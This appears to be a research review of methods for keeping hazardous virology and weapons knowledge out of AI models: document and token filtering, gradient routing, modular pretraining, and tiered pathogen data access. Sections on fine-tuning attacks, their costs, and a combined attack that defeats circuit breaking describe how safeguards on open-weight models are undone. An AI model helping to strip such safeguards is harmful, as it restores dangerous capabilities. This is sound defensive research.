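| 0 | Anything not listed below, which covers the vast majority of biological data | Open | Optional monitoring |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells | Managed access | Logs of who used the data, limits on download rates |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics spread between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Users with accredited identities | Hardware keys, watermarks in the data |
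| 3 | What makes viruses likely to infect humans transmissible, severe or resistant to immunity and treatment | Approval of each use | Work inside a secure research environment |
| 4 | What would make potential pandemic viruses worse than known natural ones | Screening in advance | Stricter identity checks in the secure environment |

In a secure research environment, scientists bring their code to the data and take out only results that have passed a check. If they train a model there on highly hazardous data, they can't export its weights.

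Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting it. An oversight committee would review each classification by a guaranteed deadline, and scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would apply to private laboratories as well as government-funded ones, and would be specific enough that two committees should classify the same data the same way. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that their categories are not yet that precise.

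The proposal covers only newly created data, so it would not help a developer remove data already on the web, and it mainly targets specialised biological models. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that Jassi Pannu, one of the paper's authors, is not concerned here about off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude. But the distinction between the two kinds of model is weakening. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) observes that scientists are starting to combine biological models with general-purpose models and AI agents.

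The levels would give a training-stage commitment a boundary that the developer didn't draw itself. For example, a company could promise to train on no data above level 1. Controls on the data would also make a filtered open-weight model safer to release, because an attacker would have more trouble finding the material needed to teach it the missing capabilities.

All this assumes that a model's abilities closely follow the type of data it was trained on. There is some support for this, since two biological models trained without viral data did worse on viral tasks. But Bloomfield and colleagues note that some models can use genetic sequences alone to predict how well a virus will reproduce, without the laboratory measurements that the higher levels protect. If models can generalise widely from sequences, the levels will need revision.

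Restrictions could also slow research in an emergency, a concern raised in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Bloomfield's group would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That should help once officials recognise the outbreak, but in the first weeks scientists may still need permission to use data on related viruses.

### The dispute over precision

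Even when people agree on which capabilities to leave out, a filter may not be able to remove them precisely enough. Wei says Anthropic decided against relying on filtering for chemical and biological weapons, though he grants that it could in principle guard against jailbreaks and stolen weights. When the company filtered out only information directly about such weapons, he says, the effect on the model's abilities was relatively small, and broader filtering had mixed results. To do better, Anthropic would probably have had to remove so much biology and chemistry that the model became much less useful to scientists, and Wei is not sure the reduction in risk would be worth it.

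He also expects filtering to become less effective as models use tools to look things up. Anthropic prefers classifiers that screen conversations, partly because it can update them when somebody finds a new way around them.

O'Brien replied that outsiders need more evidence before they accept this conclusion. Wei gave no figures. He did not say whether Anthropic had used a simple list of banned words or a more careful filter with several stages, or whether it had replaced the deleted documents with harmless ones on related subjects. O'Brien's team found that replacing deleted documents with extra general biology text prevented most of the damage to harmless knowledge. The team's filtered model, with about seven billion parameters, scored close to chance on WMDP-Bio with little loss on a general biology test.

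O'Brien accepts that precise filtering will be difficult with crude methods, and that multiple-choice tests have many limitations. O'Brien's and Wei's accounts could both be right, because a model that fails an exam on dangerous virology may still give real help to someone who asks, if it is large enough and can search the web. Better filtering would not address Wei's point about tools.

To limit the harm to science, O'Brien suggests that a company train one filtered model and then make two versions of it. Nearly all users would get the filtered version, which might cover biology at the level of a first-year doctoral student. The company would train a second copy on the excluded material and offer that copy only to registered users, such as biologists. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that access programmes for vetted scientists could build on pharmaceutical companies'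 existing rules for handling dangerous material, according to The Irish Times.

Anthropic already accepts part of this loss for most of its customers. The same newspaper reports that most biology and chemistry requests to its leading model, Fable, go to the older Opus 4.8 instead. If ordinary users can manage with an older model for biology, they might also manage with a filtered one. But Anthropic can immediately restore a trusted customer's access to Fable for these requests, while a filtered model would need further training.

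O'Brien considers filtering more important for developers of open-weight models, who have no such fallback. It is still unclear whether filtering stays precise in much larger models. EleutherAI and Geodesic Research have wanted to measure how its effects change with model size, but O'Brien said they lacked the computing power.

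## Removing whole documents from the training data

Document filtering is the simplest way to prevent a capability. A developer checks each document in the training data, such as a web page or a scientific paper, and keeps or removes the whole document. Finer methods remove only single words, or confine the dangerous knowledge to parameters that the developer can delete. *Deep Ignorance*, the study of biological knowledge by O'Brien and colleagues, is the fullest public account of document filtering.

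### Building the filter

A developer starts by defining what the model should not learn. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing test, WMDP-Bio, instead of writing their own definition. Their filter would succeed if models trained on the remaining text did badly on this test and well on others. This measure was clear, but it let them avoid the borderline cases that a company would have to settle before filtering the data for a commercial model.

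The developer then collects labelled examples to train a classifier, a program that tells hazardous documents from harmless ones. WMDP includes 24,453 scientific papers close to the target and 66,360 on general biology. Web data also contains news articles, forum posts and other kinds of text, so O'Brien's team had a language model rewrite papers as articles, lectures and exams. They also had a larger model label about 75,000 web pages, with instructions to mark borderline ones as hazardous. The classifier's finished training set had 198,184 documents, about a third of them hazardous.

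Having a language model read hundreds of millions of documents would take a lot of compute, so the next step is a keyword search, which takes far less. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model list technical terms from the hazardous papers, then dropped terms that were also common in general biology, which left 6,178. Only documents containing at least two of these terms needed further checking. The team kept the others, which made up more than 90% of the total.

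In a test on labelled documents, the keywords caught 98% of the hazardous ones. Only documents flagged by the keywords go on to the classifier, so the whole filter cannot catch a larger share. But just 44% of the documents the keywords flagged were hazardous. The test was hard, though, because many of the harmless documents were biology papers or web pages that the keywords had already flagged.

Next, a classifier scores each flagged document for how likely it is to be hazardous. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model called ModernBERT for this. It processes long documents in chunks, and the filter removes the whole document if even one chunk scores high.

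The choice of classifier is partly a question of cost. In Anthropic's experiment, which covered CBRN weapons, Chen and colleagues compared six methods:

- **Fine-tuned classifier:** a small language model trained on labelled examples of harmful and harmless text.
- **Prompted classifier:** Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model, given written rules about CBRN content and asked to flag violations.
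- **Comparison of two models, in two versions:** one model specialises in harmful CBRN text and the other does not. If the specialist is much better at predicting a document, the document is probably harmful. The team made one specialist by fine-tuning and the other by putting harmful examples in its prompt.
- **FastText:** a simple program that looks at pairs of neighbouring words and costs far less to run than even a small language model.
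- **Name matching:** a count of how densely names from a list of dangerous items appear in a document. This was the cheapest method.

The researchers had no labelled documents, so they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write some by answering harmful and harmless exam questions. They tested every method except name matching on these and calculated an F1 score for each. F1 combines precision, the share of flagged documents that are harmful, with recall, the share of harmful documents that the classifier flags:

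F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The prompted classifier scored 0.96 and the fine-tuned one 0.94, where 1 is a perfect score. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the whole training set would have cost too much, so the team used the fine-tuned classifier instead.

Chen and colleagues also tried using the prompted classifier as a second step after the fine-tuned one. The resulting model did slightly better on dangerous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data, although the filtering was meant to make it do worse. They suggest that real training documents differ from the artificial ones in the test. The prompted classifier may also have had an advantage in the test because the same model had written the test documents. A high score on artificial documents is therefore weak evidence that a filter will work on real data. Adding the list of names to the fine-tuned classifier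 made no consistent difference, so they used that classifier alone.

### Setting the threshold

The developer must also choose the score above which the filter removes a document. A lower threshold catches more hazardous documents but also removes more harmless ones. Because hazardous documents are rare, most of the documents removed can be harmless even when the filter is very accurate.

As an illustration, a dataset of 400 million documents might contain 400,000 hazardous ones (0.1%). A filter that catches 99% of the hazardous documents and wrongly removes 1% of the harmless ones would remove 396,000 hazardous documents and leave 4,000. It would also remove about 4 million harmless documents, so only about 9% of the roughly 4.4 million documents removed would be hazardous.

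The table shows what might happen if the developer moved the threshold. The percentages are again invented, but the trade-off is real.

| Threshold | Hazardous documents caught | Harmless documents wrongly removed | Hazardous documents left | Harmless documents lost | Hazardous share of what the filter removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 0.1% | 40,000 | 0.4 million | 47% |
| Middle | 99% | 1% | 4,000 | 4 million | 9% |
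| Low | 99.9% | 5% | 400 | 20 million | 2% |

This is also why F1 scores can mislead. In a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless documents, a classifier with a score of 0.94 might catch 94% of the harmful ones and wrongly flag 6% of the harmless ones. At that rate, it would remove 24 million harmless documents in the example above.

Filtering errors mostly fall on subjects close to the target, so losing 1% of the data matters more than it would if the errors were spread evenly across all subjects. Chen and colleagues found that setting their filter too aggressively did the most damage to ordinary chemistry and biology.

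O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. They set their classifier's threshold at 0.0105, so the filter removed documents with as little as a 1.05% estimated probability of being hazardous. This removed 4.96% of the documents in the annealing data, which is used at the end of pretraining. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2.02%.

Their random samples of removed documents show that this caution led the filter to remove harmless ones, including a paper on whether infections cause Crohn's disease, a news report on oil prices, a programmer's question about protecting code from copying, and a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament. The oil report and the basketball article both mentioned COVID-19, which the team identified as a common source of errors. They did not measure how often the filter was wrong on the training data itself, because they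 would have had to label a very large number of documents.

The University of Oxford (2025) said the filter removed only the relevant material, about 8–9% of the dataset. The percentage is right for the stronger of the two filters, but much of what it removed was irrelevant. O'Brien and colleagues say their filters probably have high rates of this error, and they expect better engineering to reduce them.

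### Replacing the text and training the models

Filtering leaves the developer with a smaller dataset that contains less science. A model trained on it may do worse simply because the dataset is smaller. Chen and colleagues avoided this by starting with a larger pool, so that their filtered and unfiltered datasets had the same number of documents.

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. When a filter left too little text, they reused some of the remaining documents to make up the total. They compared an unfiltered model with models trained using two filters:

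- The strong filter used only the keywords. It removed every document that contained at least two of them, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main pretraining data and 9.36% in the annealing data.
- The weak filter treated the main pretraining data in the same way, but used the classifier on the annealing data to spare harmless documents. It removed 4.96% of that data. The team replaced these documents with others that the keywords had flagged and the classifier had cleared, so that the model would still read about as much science.

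Filtering took little computing compared with training. The most demanding version, which used the classifier on all the data, needed 0.83% as much computing as training one model, while the weak filter needed 0.61%. About half the computing for the most demanding version went into having a large language model write examples to train the classifier. A developer could reuse those examples, so later filters on the same subject might need less computing.

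Training was much more expensive. Each model took about five days on 128 Nvidia H100 chips, and the team's contract for all its pretraining runs came to $476,000. A leading developer could easily afford this for an experiment, but few university groups or auditors could. If a developer finds a flaw in its filter after training, it has to retrain the model.

### What the filtered models still knew

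O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio in two ways. One was a multiple-choice test, from which they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the other, called a cloze test, they measured the probability the model gave each answer as a continuation of the question, without showing it the options together. Random guessing would score about 25% on either test.

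| Model | Multiple choice | Cloze | General knowledge (MMLU) | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% | 57.9% |
| Classifier used on all data | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% | 57.4% |

On the cloze test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice test, they still got about a third of the questions right, so filtering removed only around half of the unfiltered model's advantage over chance. The results don't show whether the models learned some relevant biology from the remaining text or found ways to rule out wrong options.

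The team checked whether the filtered model scored lower only because it lacked practice with exams. They fine-tuned an unfiltered model and a weakly filtered one on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that the keywords flagged. Both models improved by about two percentage points on WMDP-Bio, so the gap between them remained. The filtered model seems to have lacked knowledge rather than practice.

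Filtering did little damage to the models' general abilities. The strong filter lowered scores by 1.7 percentage points on MMLU, a broad exam that includes some biology. The weak filter's higher average comes almost entirely from LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The unfiltered model's LAMBADA score is 47% in one of the paper's tables and 52% in another, so the apparent improvement may not mean much.

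Chen and colleagues report that filtering reduced their model's performance on dangerous questions by 33% "relative to random baseline performance". This sounds larger than it is. The unfiltered model answered 33.7% of the questions correctly and the filtered one 30.8%, with an uncertainty of 0.4 percentage points on each. Chance was again 25%, so filtering cut the model's advantage over chance from 8.7 points to 5.8:

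1 − (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 1 − 5.8 / 8.7 ≈ 33%

In a test of 1,000 questions, the unfiltered model would get 337 right, the filtered model 308, and random guessing about 250. The drop is larger than the stated uncertainty, so it is probably real, but the filtered model still had most of the unfiltered model's knowledge of the subject. At the chosen threshold, the team found no significant loss on tests of prose, code, general knowledge, or ordinary chemistry and biology. Results for mathematics were noisier across thresholds.

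The same calculation for O'Brien and colleagues' multiple-choice test gives reductions of 42% with the strong filter and 50% with the weak one. These figures are only roughly comparable with Anthropic's, because the teams used different questions, models and data. Chen and colleagues also picked their threshold after trying several, which may make their result look slightly better than it would in a fresh test.

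Both teams worked with models that were weak in the subject even without filtering. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model of similar size to O'Brien's, scored 65% on a multiple-choice test on which O'Brien's unfiltered model scored 43%. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model reached about 50% on the full version of WMDP-Bio, to save computing for other experiments. A model trained on far more text might learn more from the documents a filter misses, so their results do not show how well the same filter would work on a leading model.

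### Fine-tuning the filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach their filtered models the missing subject by fine-tuning them on the 24,453 hazardous papers from WMDP. They went through the papers twice, which came to about 305 million tokens and 10,000 weight updates. They did four runs on each model, changing all the weights in two and training only a small set of added weights in the other two.

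This was a demanding test. The models were trained on papers that included some that experts had used to write the WMDP-Bio questions. The training was also longer than in earlier studies of recovering this kind of knowledge, which had used at most 3,000 steps and mostly far fewer.

Later accounts disagree about how far the filtered models recovered. The University of Oxford quoted Stephen Casper, who led the attacks, as saying the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) write in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that up to 10,000 steps were enough to recover the lost performance.

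The filtered models could improve with fine-tuning, but they still scored below the original unfiltered model at the end. O'Brien and colleagues use "tamper-resistant" to mean that a model stays below the unfiltered one after tampering, not that it learns nothing. Their paper shows the scores as curves without final values, so the exact share of the gap that remained isn't given.

These models did not catch up after the attack trained them twice on more than 24,000 relevant papers, so a few thousand documents missed by the filter and scattered through the training data probably would not have taught them much. This may not hold for larger models, which can learn more from each document.

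### What such an attack costs

Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one fine-tuning run for an attack of this kind costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues had reported that their attacks took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. Maiwald and colleagues treat this as the total for four runs, allow about 10 chip-hours for a run that changes all the weights, and assume a price of $5 per chip-hour.

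Maiwald and colleagues' estimate looks sound, although the cost would rise to about $170 if the 17 hours were instead the time for each run. Pretraining one of these models took about 15,600 chip-hours for 550 billion tokens. At that rate, 305 million tokens would take about nine chip-hours, close to what they assume.

They also write that reversing the safeguard would cost less than $100. This is less certain, because the $50 attack that O'Brien and colleagues tried did not fully reverse the safeguard, and nobody has shown what a full reversal would cost. Even so, a run ten times as long would cost only about $500 at the same rate, so the cost of computing is not much of an obstacle.

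A lack of suitable data, or of the skill to use it, may hold attackers back. Maiwald and colleagues assume in their estimate that the attacker already has a suitable dataset, and they note that some attackers may not know how to fine-tune a language model. O'Brien and colleagues think that collecting good data could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require help from experts. The papers they used in their own attack had already been published, so much of the expense would be in choosing the right ones. Text that would actually help someone build a weapon should be harder to find, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how the effort spent on a dataset relates to how well it works. They are less optimistic that a lack of skill would stop attackers, since anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands.

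A promise to filter training data would be easier to defend if it stated how much data and skill the developer assumes an attacker has.

### Combining filtering with circuit breaking

Filtering and post-training safeguards fail in different ways, so O'Brien and colleagues also tried combining them. For the safeguard, they used circuit breaking, which trains small additions to a model so that hazardous text produces internal activity unrelated to what it produced before. The additions leave the model's activity on ordinary text largely unchanged. In one version, the team also disturbed the model's internal activity during this training to teach it to withstand attacks that do the same.

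Before any tampering, circuit breaking worked slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice test and slightly worse on the cloze test. When the team attacked the models through their prompts, circuit breaking held up better against prompts containing 16 example questions with answers. Filtering did better on average against an automatically generated string of characters designed to draw out correct answers.

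Some attacks changed a model's internal activity directly, without changing its weights. They were surprisingly effective against the filtered models on the multiple-choice test, but not on the cloze test. The team suspects that these attacks helped the models guess from the options rather than uncovering hidden knowledge. Models with both defences resisted these attacks and the example questions better than models with filtering alone did.

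Filtering cannot stop a model from using information that somebody supplies, but circuit breaking also helped with this. To measure the effect, the team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each based on the abstract of a different hazardous paper. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and trivial with it.

The closed-book version of the test gave the models only the questions. The open-book version also gave them the abstracts, and the filtered models did well on it. The models that combined filtering with circuit breaking mostly failed to answer correctly even with the abstracts.

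None of the defences withstood a combined attack, in which the team fine-tuned the model and then gave it the abstract. Fine-tuning undid the circuit breaking, and the abstract supplied the knowledge that the filter had removed. An attacker who can download a model and obtain relevant papers can do both. For open-weight models, combining filtering with circuit breaking makes some attacks harder but doesn't keep the model from using dangerous information.

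O'Brien and colleagues argued in 2025 that a model with a search tool would give such an attacker little extra help, because the attacker could use the search tool directly. This argument is reasonable if the model only repeats what it finds, but less convincing if the model can find many papers, compare them and work out what to do next, which the attacker might not be able to do alone.

### Teaching the model false facts

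If removing documents makes a model harder to misuse, giving it false beliefs might make it harder still, because an attacker would have to correct those beliefs as well as teach the model something new. Anthropic had shown in an earlier experiment that developers can change a model's beliefs by training it on artificial documents, so O'Brien and colleagues tried using such documents to give a model false beliefs about biology.

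The researchers had Claude 3.7 Sonnet rewrite the hazardous papers in two ways. One set of rewrites contained subtle errors that a non-expert would not notice. The other replaced most of the content with muddled high-school biology. In an example that the researchers gave Claude, the anthrax bacterium became "a nuclear, cellular, acidic, mitochondrial virus". They then added each set to the annealing data of a strongly filtered model.

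Training the filtered models on papers rewritten to contain false facts made fine-tuning attacks slightly slower, as measured by multiple-choice questions. On the other tests it did not help, and it often raised the models' scores. False papers can't teach correct facts, so the team suspects that they made the models more familiar with biological language, which helped them guess. The team had also rewritten each paper separately, so the errors in different papers could contradict each other, leaving the models no consistent set of false facts to learn. A more carefully planned set of false documents might work better, but this attempt gave no reason to prefer the method to filtering alone.

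### Knowledge and tendencies

Filtering also does less to change how a model tends to behave. O'Brien and colleagues tested this on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from the safety pretraining project, one trained on data without toxic and harmful text. They fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful requests and answers, then tested them on 250 others. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant to fine-tuning than the unfiltered one, and it was much easier to manipulate with a prompt full of examples in which an assistant complied with harmful requests.

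The team's explanation is that a model needs precise knowledge to give scientific help, but not to be abusive or to try to answer a harmful request. The evidence covers only small models and a few kinds of harmful text. If the explanation is right, a developer could use document filtering to support a promise that a model lacks specified knowledge of virology, but would need other methods to support a promise that the model will not try to help with an attack.

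## Filtering single tokens and training removable parameters

A document filter keeps or removes whole pages, so it discards harmless text on the pages it removes and leaves dangerous text on the pages it keeps. Rathi and Radford measured how often medical and non-medical text appeared together in the educational web pages they used for training. Their document classifier marked 18% of the pages as medical, but only about half the tokens on those pages were medical. Only 23% of all pages contained no medical tokens.

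Two newer approaches are more precise. Token filtering leaves out single words or pieces of words. The other approach trains the model on everything but confines what it learns about a chosen subject to a small set of weights that the developer can later delete.

### How token filtering works

During pretraining, the training program adjusts the model's weights to reduce its error at predicting each token, called the loss. Suppose the training data includes the sentence "Before lunch she had to insert the catheter and call her sister." A filter for medicine should mark the words "insert the catheter". Rathi and Radford tried two ways of handling marked words:

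- **Loss masking:** the model reads the whole sentence, but the program ignores its errors on the marked words. The model gets no practice at predicting them, though it can still use them as context for the words that follow.
- **Token removal:** the program also replaces the marked words with placeholders, so the model reads "Before lunch she had to ___ ___ ___ and call her sister."

Loss masking keeps the sentence coherent, but the model may still learn something about the medical words because they remain in its input. Removing the words prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

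Either way, something has to mark the words. A list of banned terms would not work well, because "virus" belongs to medicine in one sentence and to computer security in another. Rathi and Radford labelled their data in four steps:

1. They took an existing language model, Gemma 2 9B, and a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features that each respond to a certain kind of text.
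2. They had Claude models describe the features and pick out the medical ones, which left about 600.
3. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. They then extended the mark to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, so that "insert the" would be marked along with "catheter".
4. They used 8.2 million tokens labelled this way to train a much smaller classifier, and ran that classifier on all the training data.

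The final classifier had 224 million parameters and read each text in both directions. On web pages it had an F1 score of 0.89, compared with 0.81 for a larger general-purpose model. Half of its pretraining text came from medical papers, which probably helped. The classifier does not have to grow with the model being trained, so labelling should take a smaller share of the budget for larger models.

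Medicine stands in for weapons knowledge in these experiments. It has established exams, but Rathi and Radford still had to decide what counted as medicine. They included virology and human physiology, for example, but not public health, psychology or pregnancy.

### The 7,000-fold slowdown

Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on filtered and unfiltered data. To compare them, they plotted how the unfiltered models' loss on medical text fell as training compute increased. They then read off how much compute an unfiltered model would need to match each filtered one:

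slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss

With token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtering had a larger effect on larger models.

The 7,000 figure probably depends on extending the curve beyond the models tested, and is best read as "thousands". When training data grows in proportion to model size, compute grows with the square of the size, so the smallest model in the series would have used roughly 1/900 of the compute of the largest. A slowdown of 7,000 falls outside that range. The figure describes how little the model knows on release. It doesn't imply that an attacker would need 7,000 times as much compute to restore the knowledge, because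 fine-tuning can teach the subject with far less compute than pretraining from scratch.

Filtering directly changes loss on medical text, so Rathi and Radford also tested the largest models in other ways. The filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores in biology and had no visible effect on other subjects.

They also asked the models common health questions and had Claude Sonnet 4 judge the answers. According to the paper's main text, models trained with token filtering were 10 times less correct than the unfiltered model and four times less coherent and relevant, but a figure caption gives up to 20 times and three times. Document filtering had a weaker effect. When asked how adults usually get botulism, the unfiltered model cited contaminated food, while the model trained with loss masking cited bullying, peer pressure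 and social media. The models did about equally well on ordinary instructions, though this comparison used only one training run for each.

Token filtering was also more precise than document filtering. In models with 521 million parameters, Rathi and Radford varied the share of tokens removed from 3% to 50%. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filters did less damage to knowledge of biology. This precision is worth the extra labelling when dangerous passages are scattered through useful documents. If the dangerous material is mostly in a recognisable set of specialist papers, a document filter may be enough.

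### Mistakes, timing and refusals

Token removal also held up best against fine-tuning. Its advantage over unlearning was 13-fold, compared with threefold for loss masking. Letting the model read the medical words, even without training it to predict them, seems to have made them easier to teach later. Larger models started further behind on medicine but needed less text to recover, relative to the size of their pretraining.

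Token filtering became much less effective when Rathi and Radford increased labeling errors even slightly by flipping labels at random. The best classifier already disagreed with the sparse autoencoder's labels on 11% of tokens. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the classifier's threshold to remove more text. Large enough models can still learn most of the harmless material from what remains, but models of any given size do worse on everything.

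The classifier can be trained on less precise labels. Rathi and Radford labelled whole sentences or documents instead of tokens, and the resulting token filters were only slightly worse. They also trained a strong token classifier on labels from a weak one, and it outperformed the weak one, but the same approach failed for document classifiers. Being able to use less precise labels matters for weapons knowledge, because a developer may have experts who can say which papers are dangerous but can't go through them word by word.

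Delaying loss masking until 40% of the way through training made it about 10 times less effective. Filtering only the specialist data used near the end of training should therefore be much less effective than filtering from the start.

Removing toxic text can make toxicity harder to control, but token removal made refusals easier to teach. Rathi and Radford suggest this is because a model can learn to refuse medical questions just by distinguishing words it was trained on from words it wasn't, while abuse is harder to recognise because it is mostly made of ordinary words. This explanation also fits their finding that small token-filtered models were worse than unfiltered ones at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer might therefore struggle to make a model refuse questions about one missing subject while answering questions about another.

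### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filters can only remove text that somebody has found. Gradient routing is meant to address this limitation by controlling where in the model learning happens.

Ordinary training handles each piece of text in two passes. In the forward pass, the model uses its weights to make predictions. In the backward pass, the training program calculates a gradient for each weight, which shows how changing that weight would change the error. It then adjusts the weight:

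new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

Gradient routing adds a mask that depends on the subject of the text. In its simplest form:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × mask × gradient

If the mask is 1, training on the text updates the weight as usual. If it is 0, the model still uses the weight to make its prediction, but training on that text doesn't change the weight. By choosing the masks, a developer can direct what a model learns from virology papers into a few weights, and delete those weights after training.

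Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues introduced the method in *Gradient Routing* (2024). In one experiment, they tried to remove knowledge of stories about forests and trees from a model with 28 million parameters trained on children's stories. They added extra neurons to some layers and, on selected words in the forest stories, slowed or reversed learning in those layers' original neurons. After training, they deleted the extra neurons and briefly fine-tuned the model on other stories to repair the damage. This worked better than filtering when they had labelled only some of the forest stories. They also report that the method worked on a model with 700 million parameters.

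Routing can beat filtering that uses the same labels, which Cloud and colleagues attribute to an effect they call absorption. Once some labelled text has made a group of weights specialise in a subject, similar unlabelled text tends to train the same weights. They saw a related effect when they routed only the word "California" to one dimension of a model's internal activity, and that dimension also came to represent Oregon, Colorado and Texas.

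### Selective gradient masking

Cloud and colleagues masked the signals passing between parts of the network, which also disturbed learning in other weights. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, instead calculated all the gradients normally and then set some of them to zero. Their method divides the weights into a removable part and a general part, and treats text in three ways:

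| Text | Forward pass | Which weights learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject to remove | The whole model makes the prediction | Only the removable weights |
| Labelled as harmless | The removable weights are off | Only the general weights |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | The whole model makes the prediction | All the weights |

Training on harmless text with the removable weights off teaches the model to manage without them. After training, the developer sets them to zero.

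Shilov and colleagues first tried to remove Spanish from a 64-million-parameter model trained on stories in English and Spanish. In one test, they left 20% of the Spanish text, about 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the removable weights, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. This leakage shrank as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all of it, though filtering left the model's English slightly better.

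They then tried to remove knowledge of biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia and compared their method with two filters. The weak filter removed biology articles, while the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. The table gives each model's compute penalty, which is how much less compute an unfiltered model would need to do equally well.

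| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% |

A penalty of 95% means the model did only as well as an unfiltered one trained with 5% of the compute. Some penalties are negative because the filtered models spent less of their training on biology and more on other subjects.

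Shilov and colleagues emphasise that their model knew less biology than the filtered ones at any given level of performance on other subjects. But the weak filter removed nearly as much biology with far less damage to neighbouring subjects, so on these figures many developers would reasonably prefer it. Shilov and colleagues reply that larger models can learn from very few examples, so the text a filter misses may affect those models more than it affected the ones in this experiment.

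To test recovery, they fine-tuned each model on an equal mix of biology and other text until it matched the unfiltered model on biology. A model treated with the unlearning method RMU needed about 13 million tokens of biology. The weakly filtered model needed 85 million, and the strictly filtered and masked models each needed 92 million. The masked model may have recovered more slowly partly because it was slightly worse in general. Compared with filtered models of equal general ability, it recovered about as quickly as the weakly filtered one.

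### Modular pretraining

Both of those studies removed one subject at a time. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended the idea to several subjects, so that a developer could train one model and switch each subject on or off. The method, known as GRAM, works as follows:

1. The developer adds a small module of extra neurons to every layer for each sensitive subject.
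2. On general text, the general weights make the predictions and learn from them. Sometimes the program also switches on a random module, so that the model works well with or without it.
3. On virology text, for example, the general weights and the virology module make the predictions together. The module always learns from the text, while the general weights learn from it only some of the time.
4. After training, the developer deletes or switches off the modules that a user should not have.

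Roland and colleagues measure success with a compute ratio, which is the fraction of its training an unfiltered model had completed when it reached the same loss as the model being tested. A ratio of 1 means the two models perform equally well, and 0.5 means the tested model did as well as the unfiltered one halfway through training. Rathi and Radford used a different measure, so these ratios can't be compared with the 7,000-fold slowdown.

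The first test used a 26-million-parameter model and children's stories with four removable topics. With the relevant module on, the model had a ratio of 0.95, compared with 0.96 for models trained on filtered data. On deleted topics, the ratios were 0.77 and 0.78, respectively. After a little fine-tuning, they rose to 0.86 and 0.87, while a model that had undergone unlearning recovered to 0.98.

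The main experiment used models with 800 million parameters and four more realistic subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, and the programming language Lisp as a stand-in for specialist code. Each subject had about 40 million tokens, compared with 16 billion tokens of general text. Deleting a module worked about as well as filtering out its subject, with little effect on general performance. Fine-tuning on about half a million tokens per subject mostly restored an unlearned model's knowledge, but not that of the modular or filtered models. This was a modest attack, and Roland and colleagues expect partial recovery with much more data.

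With half the labels removed, the modular model had a ratio of 0.60 on deleted subjects, compared with 0.85 for filtering. This is the best evidence for the method, since real datasets are never fully labelled. However, real classifiers tend to miss particular kinds of document, and random gaps in the labels don't reproduce that.

Roland and colleagues also trained models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, but did only one run at each of the two largest sizes. Larger models fell further behind the unfiltered model on deleted subjects. In a post about the work, they add that the larger models were still better at those subjects than the smaller ones in absolute terms. A developer therefore can't assume that removing a subject will keep a very large model below a fixed level of danger.

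The main advantage of modular pretraining is that it takes fewer training runs to produce several versions of a model. Filtering needed five runs to produce five versions, while modular pretraining needed one, and its four modules give 16 possible combinations. But a developer who wants only one filtered version saves no training and has to use a more complicated process.

### Training a new model from an unlearned one

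Developers often use distillation, in which they train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) found that when the teacher has undergone unlearning, a student that starts with random weights learns the behaviour the teacher shows but not the knowledge it suppresses.

The fresh start matters because a model that already had the unwanted knowledge kept it in its weights even after it was trained to imitate a model that had never seen that knowledge. Its outputs changed, but a few steps of fine-tuning brought the knowledge back.

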